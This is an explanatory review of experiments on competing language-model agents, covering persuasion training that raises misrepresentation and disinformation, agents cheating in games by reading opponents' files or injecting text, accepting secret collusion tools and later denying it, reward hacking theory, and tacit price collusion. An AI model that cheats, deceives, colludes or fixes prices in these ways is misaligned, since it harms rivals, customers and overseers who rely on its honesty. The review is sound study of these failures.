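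This link between brevity and error depends on the task. The experiment switched off the model's separate reasoning mode and gave it no calculator, so it could only do long multiplication by writing out its working. With a calculator, it could give short answers that were also correct, and the same charge might do no harm. The market also had no penalty for wrong answers, whereas many real customers would notice that 90% of the answers were wrong and leave. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that priced both accuracy and brevity, but their figures suggest how one might work. With the fine in place and a charge of 0.1 per token, the average agent that evolved under the fine would earn about 26 units a round, while the average agent that evolved under the token charge would lose 366. At the original charge of 1 per token, both would go bankrupt. The designer of such a market would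 therefore have to get the relative prices of accuracy and brevity right.

### Training on what an audience prefers

Competition can also change a model's weights. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon listings, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Every prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 audience members, each with its own persona.

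The simpler training method is rejection fine-tuning. For each product, the model writes two pitches, including the reasoning behind them, which differ because of randomness in its writing. Each of the 20 customers chooses one, and the model then trains only on the pitch that most of them preferred.

The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each customer thought of the two pitches. If a is the product description, m₁ and m₂ are the pitches and tᵢ is the written opinion of customer i, the quantity that training minimises is

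L_text feedback = L_rejection − Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂), summed over the 20 customers.

Here π is the probability the model assigns to that opinion. The added term is smallest when the model predicts the opinions well, which should help it learn which parts of a pitch worked.

El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new cases for each task, against the same models before training. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o then checked each message for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback.

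| Task and model | Win rate after training | Harm | Messages with it before | Messages with it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | | Populism | 26.69% | 29.87% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
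| | | Populism | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by more than a quarter. The paper mostly reports relative increases, which sound much larger than the absolute ones. For example, its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's pitches, or about three more per thousand. The 188.6% rise in disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts, is substantial by either measure.

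The abstract also combines results from different conditions. It pairs a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes from Llama with increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen. The general pattern in the table does not depend on these pairings.

A simple calculation suggests that misrepresentation in the sales task was mostly a side effect of training rather than the cause of the higher win rate. If every pitch flagged as misleading had won for certain, instead of half the time, the 2.60% of Llama's pitches that were flagged would have added at most 1.3 points to its win rate, which rose by 5.9. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, unless GPT-4o missed most of the misleading pitches. For Qwen's social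 media posts, the same calculation gives at most 2.4 points of the 7.5-point gain. Populist language could have contributed more in elections, because over a quarter of the statements contained it.

One of the paper's examples shows how a preference for detailed pitches might lead a model to invent details. The original description of a watch case did not mention its material, and neither did the model's pitch before training. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch claimed "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described soft, flexible silicone. If customers like concrete detail, a model that has run out of true details can appeal to them by inventing more. This would be similar to the arithmetic market, where silence brought wrong answers.

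### What training can't select

Training can reinforce only behaviour that the model already tries. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) show this with a small Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning to set prices. Against a copy of itself, the model learned to add a fixed markup to its costs and ignore its rival. Against a program that copied the model's last price, it learned to keep prices high. Against a program that undercut it in about half of all periods, it learned to match the cuts.

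A costly price war would have stopped this third rival from undercutting for ten periods, and early in a training episode it would have earned the model about one period's normal profit more than matching the rival's price. But the model almost never tried one. Each of nine training runs produced only 5 to 23 price wars in roughly 40,000 replies to an undercut, too few for training to reinforce. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one reply in ten and trained the model as if the choice had been its own, all four runs learned to start price wars without being forced. Much simpler learning programs that tried every price also found the strategy in 49 of 50 runs, although they needed thirty times as much experience.

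The same limit should apply to deception. If a model never wrote a false claim, rejection fine-tuning on an audience's votes would have none to reinforce. The untrained models in *Moloch's Bargain* already made some false claims, and most bidders in *Evolving Deception* lied before their first revision. Reducing dishonesty before agents start to compete might therefore help more than one would expect from the initial rates alone, but none of these studies tested this.

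### When a strategy spreads through a group

A strategy can also spread because agents see it work for others. The agents make different choices, and a shared history lets them see which had the best payoffs and copy those. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B not to "collude" in a group game, then tested whether experience would undo the training. Eight copies of the model played three rounds and saw everyone's earlier choices.

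An agent colludes in this game by investing its money in a shared pool. If enough agents invest, everyone's capital grows by 20%; otherwise, the investors lose 20% and the others keep what they had. When at least four agents had to invest, the untrained model initially invested 76.8% of the time. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers cut this to 57.1%, and reinforcement learning to 35.7%.

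When the game required only two or four investors, investment rose again over the three rounds. In one group trained by reinforcement learning, the number of agents investing rose from five to seven and then to all eight. When the game required six or eight investors, early attempts usually failed and investment often fell almost to zero. The size of the reward mattered less than the number of investors required.

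The payoffs explain both results. With a threshold of four, an agent's choice affects its own payoff only if at most three others invest. Investing earns it 20% if exactly three others invest and loses it 20% if fewer do. So investing makes sense when exactly three other investors are more likely than fewer. An agent that has just seen five of eight invest has good reason to think this is the case, while one that has just seen a failed attempt has reason to think the opposite.

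The word "collusion" is misleading for this game. The prompt tells agents to maximise their final capital and describes a public pool that benefits everyone when it succeeds. It mentions no customers or other outsiders who would lose from the pool's success. The experiment shows that a record of success can override a trained preference, which is worrying if the preference protects someone. It doesn't show that a group would override a preference that visibly protected someone. Three rounds are also weak evidence of a lasting norm.

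Han and colleagues found a clearer conflict in a bargaining game. Some of its eight agents aimed to raise a number, such as a city's night-time noise limit, and the others aimed to lower it. After each round, each agent's score was the actual change divided by the change it had proposed, limited to between −1 and 1. Suppose bar owners are in the majority and the limit rises from 70 to 72 decibels. A residents' representative who proposed 65 scores 2/(−5) = −0.4, but proposing 74 would have scored 2/4 = 0.5. The score therefore rewards the representative for giving up the residents' cause, which is reward hacking through a badly chosen goal.

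Agents switched sides more often when their side was badly outnumbered, and the untrained Qwen model and GPT-4.1-mini did so more as the six rounds went on. However, a Qwen model trained to keep to its role rarely switched in any round. Its trained behaviour held up well in this test, although the paper concludes that trained behaviour is fragile.

This kind of drift can also happen without competition. In another of the paper's tests, a single agent could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone or pay more to use a programming tool. After several easy problems that did not need the tool, it also used the tool less on hard ones. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. In other experiments, some apparent effects of rivals may likewise come from agents learning the wrong lesson from recent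 success.

### How much depends on simulated judges

The arithmetic market needed no judge, since each sum has one correct answer. In the bidding and audience experiments, a language model picked the winners, so the results depend on that model's preferences and on what it can check.

The client in *Evolving Deception* could not check bidders' claims, and its prompt told it to decide only from their statements. The first criterion was whether a bidder had "explicitly" promised to meet the requirements, which comes close to telling the client to reward promises, whether or not they were true. Ying and colleagues found that human experts agreed with the client's choice in 96% of 50 sampled sessions, so the GPT-4o client was not unusually gullible. But the experts had to judge from the same conversations. A real client could ask for references, withhold payment until the shop worked, or refuse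 to hire the same developer again. The experiment included none of these measures, any of which would make false promises less profitable.

The audience in *Moloch's Bargain* was an odd sample of shoppers and voters, with personas drawn from a set of fictional characters that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou therefore repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training improved the win rates again. Misrepresentation and populism also rose again, by an average of 18.0% and 19.3% respectively in relative terms. Other harms depended on the audience. With the new audience, disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

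GPT-4o judged whether outputs were harmful, using a definition for each type of harm. A message counted as disinformation if it contained any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. Changing a death toll from 78 to 80 would count, but so would adding a correct figure from elsewhere, while an invented quotation with no numbers would pass. A pitch counted as misrepresentation if it recommended, justified or played down unfair or deceptive conduct, a definition poorly suited to detecting a false claim about a watch case. Human labels for 20 examples of each harm mostly matched GPT-4o's, though less well for unsafe encouragement. The paper's measures of uncertainty come from running GPT-4o's check three times, so they don't show how much the results would change if the researchers trained the models again.

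El and Zou argue that simulated customers may become realistic in one respect, because software agents may do more of people's shopping. Sellers' models would then compete to persuade other language models in real markets too. This is plausible, but a real shopping agent could check a pitch against the product's specifications or reviews, which the simulated customers could not do.

They also tested the sales pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products, choosing between one written before training and one written after. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The reported p-value, below 0.001, assumes that all 925 choices were independent. But each person judged about 25 pairs and each pair had about 19 judges, so the true uncertainty is greater. The test is good evidence that training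 on simulated customers can produce pitches that real people prefer. But at the rate GPT-4o found in the simulation, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a misrepresentation, far too few to tell whether people reward false claims or just better writing.

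## Winning by cheating rather than by better play

An agent can also beat a rival by exploiting a fault in the system or breaking the rules, rather than by bidding, planning or persuading better. This is reward hacking in the narrow sense. Game records alone rarely reveal it, because a well-informed move looks the same whether the agent inferred its rival's plans or read them in a file it was not supposed to open.

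### Planted shortcuts

Roth and colleagues planted shortcuts in text games so that they could count instances of cheating. The agent could browse a simulated set of files between moves. Some were harmless, such as notes on past matches, and others offered a way to cheat. The researchers' program handled every command to open or change a file and recorded a hack whenever the agent used a planted shortcut. No person or language model had to judge the agent's conduct, but the method misses any cheating the researchers did not plan for.

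The two-player games included Battleship, a blind auction and several negotiations, and their shortcuts gave access to the opponent's instructions or input. Each trial consisted of three games, and the agent kept its memory from one to the next. A trial counted as hacked if the agent used the shortcut even once.

| Model | Read the opponent's instructions | Added text to the opponent's input |
|---|---|---|
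| GLM-5.1 | 60.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 28.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 26.5% | 2.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 25.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, o3, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with about 35 trials per model, so 2.9% would be a single trial. Reading was much more common than tampering, and it is also easier to excuse than writing false instructions for an opponent. Agents were told in the prompt to follow the rules of the game, but they were also told that they had access to the files and that these included summaries of earlier matches. An agent looking for those summaries might open the wrong file, and Roth and colleagues accept that some agents may have been curious rather than dishonest.

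A model that never cheats in one test may still cheat in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and o3 never used the shortcuts in two-player games, but they exploited planted bugs in single-player puzzles in 36% and 35% of trials. Some models may also play fairly only because they don't look for a way to cheat. In a test with Wordle, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 always read the answer file when the prompt told them where it was, but never when they had to find it.

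A separate experiment tested whether agents cheat more against opponents they believe to be strong. Five models played copies of themselves at Battleship, the blind auction and a game in which each player tries to make the other say a secret word. The prompt either described the opponent in one sentence as very weak, very capable or cutting-edge, or gave no description. For most models the description changed the hack rate by less than one standard error, even though hack rates in the single-player puzzles rose with difficulty. Rates varied a great deal between models and between games. With only 5 to 15 trials per combination, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The description may also not have made the game seem much harder, because the opponent was the same model each time and the agent could see how well it played.

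### Chess, then and now

The best-known early case is from early 2025, when Palisade Research had models play chess against an engine too strong for them. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), some reasoning models tampered with the chess environment without being prompted to, and o3 did so in 88% of runs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length before answering, cheated only after explicit nudging.

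Later models vary widely in how often they cheat. In *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents played chess or Go from a favourable position against another model. The opponent's settings revealed a way to consult a game engine, and consulting it counted as cheating. Grok 4.7 cheated in 100% of games, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93%, GPT-6 Sol in 82%, GPT-6 Astra in 25% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 2%. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated.

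These rates depend on the prompt's wording. In a different chess test, the original prompt stated that the aim was to measure the agent's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". When Phan and colleagues changed the aim to measuring chess ability "with other players", the share of games in which GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's share fell from 30% to 0%, with 20 games in each condition. They argue that the original wording set an impossible task and left it unclear what the tester expected. But the new wording also made the task sound easier, so agents may have had less reason to cheat.

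A model that rarely cheats in one setting may cheat often in another. Claude Fable 5.1 almost never cheated at board games, but it read or copied a competitor's work in every one of its business assignments. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 1.7% of the coding trials in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) but averaged 48.8% across nine CheatBench categories.

Whether an agent cheats depends on its access to the game as well as its willingness. *TextCraft* (2026) reports that an audit of a strategy-game tournament found no exploitation of the game's software in the 270 games played by the three top-ranked models. These models could only submit orders, couldn't see the game's code and remembered nothing from earlier games, so they had little chance to find a bug.

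### Accepting a secret advantage

In those tests, the agent had to find its own way to cheat. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, instead offered agents an unfair advantage they could refuse in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Players can also freeze a neighbour for five steps.

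One tool let an agent exchange secret messages with another player, and the other gave both partners secret strategic hints. An agent that accepted a tool chose a partner, who also had to agree before the tool would work. The standard offer stated that the game designer had chosen to provide the tool and that it was "unfair to other players". Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer.

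Zeng and Rudzicz then described the same tools in five other ways. The table shows how often four of the models accepted the secret channel.

| Description of the offer | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: from the designer, secret and unfair | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral wording | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| No mention of the designer | 52% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
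| No statement that it is unfair | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ethical concerns added | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Ethical concerns and possible penalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both models that refused the standard offer often accepted the same private channel when neutral wording replaced the hostile language. Someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to call the tool unfair, so a model's refusal of the standard offer is weak protection against collusion.

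Accepting a tool did not always lead to using it. GPT-4.1 accepted every standard offer, but only 30% of its channel offers and 3% of its hint offers led to a working alliance, because it often chose Claude as its partner and Claude always declined. The researchers studied behaviour after acceptance only in four small open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Liar's Bar, once two of these models had the secret channel, their rate of challenging other players' claims fell from 97.6% to 30.7%. They revealed their cards in 79.6% of their messages and promised not to challenge each other in 73.7%.

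According to the paper, the agents were not prompted to make these promises. However, its published invitation to a hint alliance requires agents to agree never to challenge their partner if they join, and the invitation for the channel uses the same template. The hints also included instructions for allies not to challenge each other. The agents therefore seem to have followed a pact that the experimenters had largely written.

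The effect on the other players depended on the game. In Liar's Bar, the allies' average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game after they got the channel, but the other two players' average barely moved, from 2.99 to 3.06. Before the alliance began, those two were already about that far below the 3.89 that players in the same position averaged when nobody had a tool, though Zeng and Rudzicz count them as victims because of this gap. The evidence of harm is clearer in Cleanup, where the outsiders' average fell from 5.54 to 0.32 with the channel and from 6.19 to 0.06 with the hints, while the allies made no significant gain in either case. The allies used the freezing action about as often as before, so they had probably stopped freezing each other and frozen the outsiders more instead.

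### Does an offer count as permission?

A game designer decides the rules, so an agent could reasonably treat the designer's offer as a new rule. "Unfair" might then mean only that the tool is very powerful, like a strong card in a board game. Zeng and Rudzicz regard refusal as the right response because the tool disadvantages players who have not agreed to it and cannot detect it. They add that most models accepted about as often when the offer did not mention the designer. But without that mention, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell by half, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 100% to 0%. Even the version without the designer does not describe the tool as against the rules.

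The version that warned of possible penalties, such as disqualification, came closest to a prohibition. With that warning, none of the eight larger models accepted the channel, while three of the four small ones still did in 33% to 51% of cases. The larger models may have refused either because the tool was against the rules or to avoid a penalty.

A better control would keep the tool, its benefits and the chance of detection the same, and change only one sentence about the rules. That sentence would allow private alliances in one version, forbid them without any penalty in another, and not mention them in a third. An agent that refused only when the rules forbade alliances would be treating silence as permission, while one that accepted in all three versions would be knowingly breaking a rule.

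The experiment also included fair tools, which were available to every player. Eleven of the twelve models accepted these at least 95% of the time. Ten of those eleven had also accepted the unfair tools, so they may simply accept whatever the designer offers by default. The eleventh, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted every fair tool and refused every unfair one in the standard offers. The twelfth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused the fair tools too, so its refusal of the unfair ones is poor evidence that it was protecting the other players.

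CheatBench tested a prohibition more directly. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompts cut GPT-6 Astra's average cheating score across all ten categories from 47.4% to 2.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46.0% to 13.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%. This suggests that much of Astra's cheating depended on the rule being unstated, but most of Gemini's did not. The reminder may also have suggested to the models that someone was checking. Phan and colleagues argue that people rarely list every forbidden act, and that a job interviewer shouldn't have to tell candidates not to copy. Their argument is convincing for a job test, where everyone knows the custom, but less so for a card game about lying.

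Agents' later statements are another clue to whether they thought the secret channel was allowed. Zeng and Rudzicz took newer models that had accepted a neutrally worded offer and asked them to say publicly whether they had accepted it. When the observer could not check the record and there was no penalty, GPT-5.5 denied accepting the secret channel in 7 of 15 cases. It never denied this when the observer could check, and it never denied accepting a fair tool. An agent that thought the channel was allowed would have less reason to hide it. But there were only ten fair-tool cases for GPT-5.5, and in Liar's Bar a false public statement might be part of the game.

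### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that incomplete evaluation always distorts behaviour. They adapt an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of their job that the employer can't measure. If they are right, better rules and fewer faults would not be enough to prevent this.

Their main result rests on four axioms. The quality of work has several dimensions, the evaluation captures fewer dimensions than there are, the agent's effort responds to the evaluation, and effort is limited. They also assume that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities, with diminishing returns to effort on each. The weight on quality i is

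λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

Here wᵢ is how much the agent's owner values that quality and rᵢ is how much the evaluation rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the owner's aims, drives the agent.

Suppose a sales agent has ten hours to divide between writing a pitch and checking that its claims are true, and the evaluation covers only the pitch. The owner gives each task a weight of 1, and the evaluation also gives the pitch a weight of 1. The quality of each task equals the square root of the hours spent on it. The owner would want five hours on each. If λ is 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 for the pitch and 0.5 for checking, so its best plan is to spend eight hours on the pitch and two on checking. The total value to the owner then falls from 4.47 to 4.24. Wang and Huang prove that, under their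 assumptions, some loss of this kind always occurs.

The assumptions are less secure than the proof. If λ is 0, the agent spends five hours on each task even though nobody evaluates the checking. Wang and Huang take it as an axiom that effort responds to evaluation, and argue that alignment training could not work otherwise. But training might work by making the agent adopt the owner's aims, and its effort would then not need to depend on evaluation. How close λ is to 0 therefore has to be measured by experiment for each model, and the paper reports no experiments.

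The model also treats the uncovered qualities as having no effect on the score, but a single number can reflect many qualities at once. If the sales agent's score were the sum of the two qualities, the agent would do best by dividing its time as the owner wants, even though the score is one-dimensional. Wang and Huang object that one score discards information about the separate qualities. That loss makes the score less useful for diagnosing faults, but it doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to neglect any quality. The difficulty is building a score that weighs every quality correctly.

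The result also depends on the agent being able to adjust its effort finely. If the sales agent could only split its time equally or spend all ten hours on the pitch, it would choose the equal split because the weighted total is higher (3.35 against 3.16). In a related result, Skalse and colleagues prove that, under their own definition of hacking, when an agent has a finite set of policies that differ in their effects, there is always a useful proxy that differs from the true reward but can't be hacked.

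Wang and Huang extend the argument to agents with many tools, using a fifth axiom that pairs of tools create new qualities to evaluate. If every pair does, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 20 tools at least 210. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would then cover at most 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 48% with 20. But these percentages count every quality equally, and many of the uncovered ones might hardly matter to the owner.

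Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem predicts neglect, such as spending too little time checking claims, rather than cheating, such as reading a rival's private instructions. Wang and Huang consider agents that actively weaken their own evaluation only as a conjecture. Their "equilibrium" is one agent's best response to one fixed evaluation, and they leave competing agents to future work. Competition could encourage cheating if the evaluation measures only whether an agent wins, not how. It could also discourage cheating, since a rival that loses to a cheat has good reason to look for evidence and report it.

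## How pricing agents reach high prices without communicating

Agents that sell competing products can keep prices high without cheating or messaging each other. In theory, they can do this if each seller cares about future profits and expects its rival to punish a price cut. Experiments have repeatedly found high prices among language-model agents that could not communicate, but it is much less certain that a threat of punishment keeps those prices high.

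### When undercutting doesn't pay

Suppose two sellers each pay $1 per unit, and each sells 10 − 2p + q units per round, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. Each seller's profit per round is then (p − 1)(10 − 2p + q). For a given q, a seller earns the most in that round by charging (12 + q)/4. When both do this, each charges $4 and earns $18, which is the Nash equilibrium. If they instead chose one price to maximise their joint profit, each would charge $5.50 and earn $20.25.

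At $5.50, each seller can gain by undercutting. One that drops to $4 while its rival stays at $5.50 sells 7.5 units instead of 4.5 and earns $22.50 in that round. Now suppose the rival follows GRIM, so that both charge $4 in every later round. With a discount factor of d, keeping the price high is worth 20.25/(1 − d), and undercutting is worth 22.5 + 18d/(1 − d). Keeping it high is at least as good if

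d ≥ (22.5 − 20.25)/(22.5 − 18) = 0.5.

A cheating agent would earn slightly more by charging (12 + 5.5)/4 = $4.375 instead of $4. Its profit would be about $22.78, which would raise the threshold to about 0.53.

Shorter punishments require more patience. If both sellers charge $4 for two rounds and then return to $5.50, the discount factor has to be at least 0.67. A single round at $4 can't deter the most profitable price cut, because it costs the cheating seller $2.25 and the cut brings in an extra $2.53.

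The same example shows why punishment is hard to recognise in price data. A seller that maximises only this round's profit charges (12 + q)/4 when its rival charges q, so it lowers its price by 25 cents for every dollar its rival cuts. Two sellers' prices can therefore move together even if neither is punishing the other. To be evidence of punishment, a seller's response must be stronger than this and must make the rival's price cut unprofitable.

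### Two GPT-4 agents in a market

The best-known experiment comes from Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which they revised in August 2026. Two sellers competed for 300 periods, each with its own GPT-4 agent setting the price. The market uses logit demand, in which customers choose between the two products or buy nothing, and the shares shift smoothly as prices change. With a cost of 1 per unit, seller 1 sells

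100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units, where the final 1 stands for buying nothing. At the Nash price of 1.47, each seller earns 22.29 per period. At 1.92, the price a monopolist who owned both firms would choose, each earns 33.75. The best cut from there would earn about 41 once, so by the arithmetic above, GRIM would sustain the monopoly price at any discount factor above about 0.39.

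The agents never saw the demand formula. Each period's prompt gave the cost and a price above which no customer would buy. It also included a record of the last 100 periods, with both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit, and two files, one of plans and one of insights, that the agent had written in the previous period. The agent reasoned about this information, rewrote the files and set a price. The prompt did not mention coordination, retaliation or the fact that the rival was a computer program.

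Fish and colleagues compared two instruction texts, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore many strategies. The "profit" text added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The "undercutting" text encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more.

Both texts led to prices above the competitive level over the last 50 periods. With the undercutting text, the average price was 1.69, nearly halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price, and the average profit was 28.6. The profit text led to substantially higher prices (p < 0.00001), some above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level.

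When the researchers asked agents with each text whether undercutting would sell more, all 20 answers for each text were yes. The undercutting text therefore gave the agents no new information, but the wording seems to have changed which considerations they acted on. This is a problem for sellers who want to avoid price fixing, because neither text looks like an invitation to do it.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the same prompts. The profit text again led to higher prices (p = 0.00006), with 76% of its runs ending above the Nash price but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the undercutting text, the average price was below the Nash price, and only 29% of runs exceeded it. The wording therefore affected prices in this model too, but the experiment did not replicate the finding that both texts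 raise prices.

### Are the agents avoiding price wars?

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation for the high prices in the 88,419 sentences of the agents' plans. Only 239 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profit text, whose prices were higher.

To test whether an agent's written plans affect its price, the researchers reset a finished run to an early period, between 2 and 13, and replaced one agent's plans with a sentence from another run, such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". They also erased the agent's written insights, in case these contradicted the new plan. Then they compared its next price with the one it had originally set.

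Across 3,024 such comparisons, the implanted sentences raised the price by 0.039 on average. Fish and colleagues put this at about 5% of the monopoly price's markup over cost, though 0.039 is closer to 4% of that 0.92 markup. The increase was 0.058 with the undercutting text and 0.020 with the profit text. The researchers suggest that agents with the profit text were already inclined to avoid price wars, so the implanted sentences added less.

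Erasing the insights can't explain the result by itself. In a parallel test with 4,032 comparisons, the researchers also erased the insights but implanted plans to undercut the competitor, and prices fell by 0.038. The agents' written plans clearly affected their prices, but fear of a price war may not have been the reason. The implanted sentences about price wars also included advice not to cut the price much, or not to keep undercutting, and an agent could follow that advice without expecting retaliation. Implanting the advice without mentioning a price war would test whether that fear matters.

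The third piece of evidence is a regression on periods 101 to 300. It predicts an agent's price from its own and its rival's prices in the previous period, allowing for a different average price for each firm in each run. Garra ran the same regression for DeepSeek.

| Model and text | Weight on own last price | Weight on rival's last price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit text | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4, undercutting text | 0.280 | 0.022 |
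| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit text | 0.919 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting text | 0.829 | 0.165 |

If a rival cuts its price by $1 for one period, GPT-4 with the profit text lowers its own price by about 10 cents in the next period. Because the agent's price also depends on its own last price, it is still about 5 cents lower one period later and 2 cents lower after that. Fish and colleagues interpret this as punishment that fades over several periods. The response was stronger with the text that produced higher prices, as one would expect if punishment supported those prices.

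The response is small, however. Tran and Yu calculated that in this market, a seller maximising only its current profit would lower its price by 29 to 44 cents for every dollar a rival cut. GPT-4 lowered its price by 10 cents, and the regression implies a total response of about 20 cents even if the rival's cut were permanent. A seller that adjusted its prices slowly, with no intention of punishing rivals, could produce the same results. But the regression averages over ordinary price movements, and agents might react more strongly to a large, deliberate cut.

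Garra's results also complicate the punishment account. When given the undercutting text, DeepSeek agents responded more strongly to their rivals but set lower prices. Garra warns that these agents settled on a price sooner than GPT-4 did, so the regression may mostly describe prices that had stopped changing.

### Newer models and other markets

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-text experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's leading model, at a high reasoning setting. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72, still well above the Nash price of 1.47. The average profit was 27.19, a little less than halfway from the Nash level to the monopoly level. GPT-4 had come close to monopoly profits with the same text, so two years of progress left prices high but did not increase profits.

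Agents also kept prices high in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer, which should make high prices harder to sustain. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested such a market in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, using an otherwise similar set-up. Two agents that saw the full price history kept prices so high that buyers received only 15% of the gains from trade. Buyers received 95% when the agents saw only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 periods.

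In an auction, bidders collude by bidding low. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth v to both, with the winner paying its own bid. The one-round equilibrium is for both to bid v and earn nothing. If both bid almost nothing, they would share the wins and earn about 0.5v each per auction. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments earned 0.115v each on average, so the auctioneer received about 77% of the item's value. Agents told that higher bids win more often earned 0.006v. Fish and colleagues ran each version of the instructions 12 times.

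Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing markets between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this in Cournot competition, where firms choose quantities and the total supply determines the price. Two firms could each make two products, and each had a lower unit cost for one of them (40 instead of 50). The price of each product was 100 minus half its total quantity. The agents played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be, could see the 15 most recent rounds, and kept notes on their plans and insights.

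In the one-round equilibrium, both firms make both products and earn about 1,444 each. If each firm makes only the product that is cheaper for it to produce, as a monopolist would, each earns 1,800. A firm that re-entered the other's market could earn 200 more for one round, but would earn about 356 less in every later round if both firms then returned to the equilibrium. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the products completely, and buyers' total gain was about 73% of what it would have been in equilibrium.

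Lin and colleagues report that agents never re-entered a market they had left, and infer that the agents expected retaliation. But they did not test this by forcing a re-entry, and the agents may simply have stopped experimenting. Some specialisation also saves money when costs differ by this much, although the firms divided the products even when costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50. Many of the six models divided the markets, but only a few restricted output enough to harm buyers. *Institutional AI* (2026) later chose this experiment to replicate.

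### Q-learning needs far more practice

Before language models, research on this kind of collusion mostly used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from its own profits. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) built the market that Fish and colleagues later adopted and had two Q-learning programs compete in it.

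Each program could charge 15 different prices and remembered both sellers' last prices, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. It kept a table with a value, Q, for every price in every situation. After charging price p in situation s and reaching situation s′, it updated one entry:

new Q(s, p) = 0.85 × old Q(s, p) + 0.15 × [profit + 0.95 × highest Q in s′].

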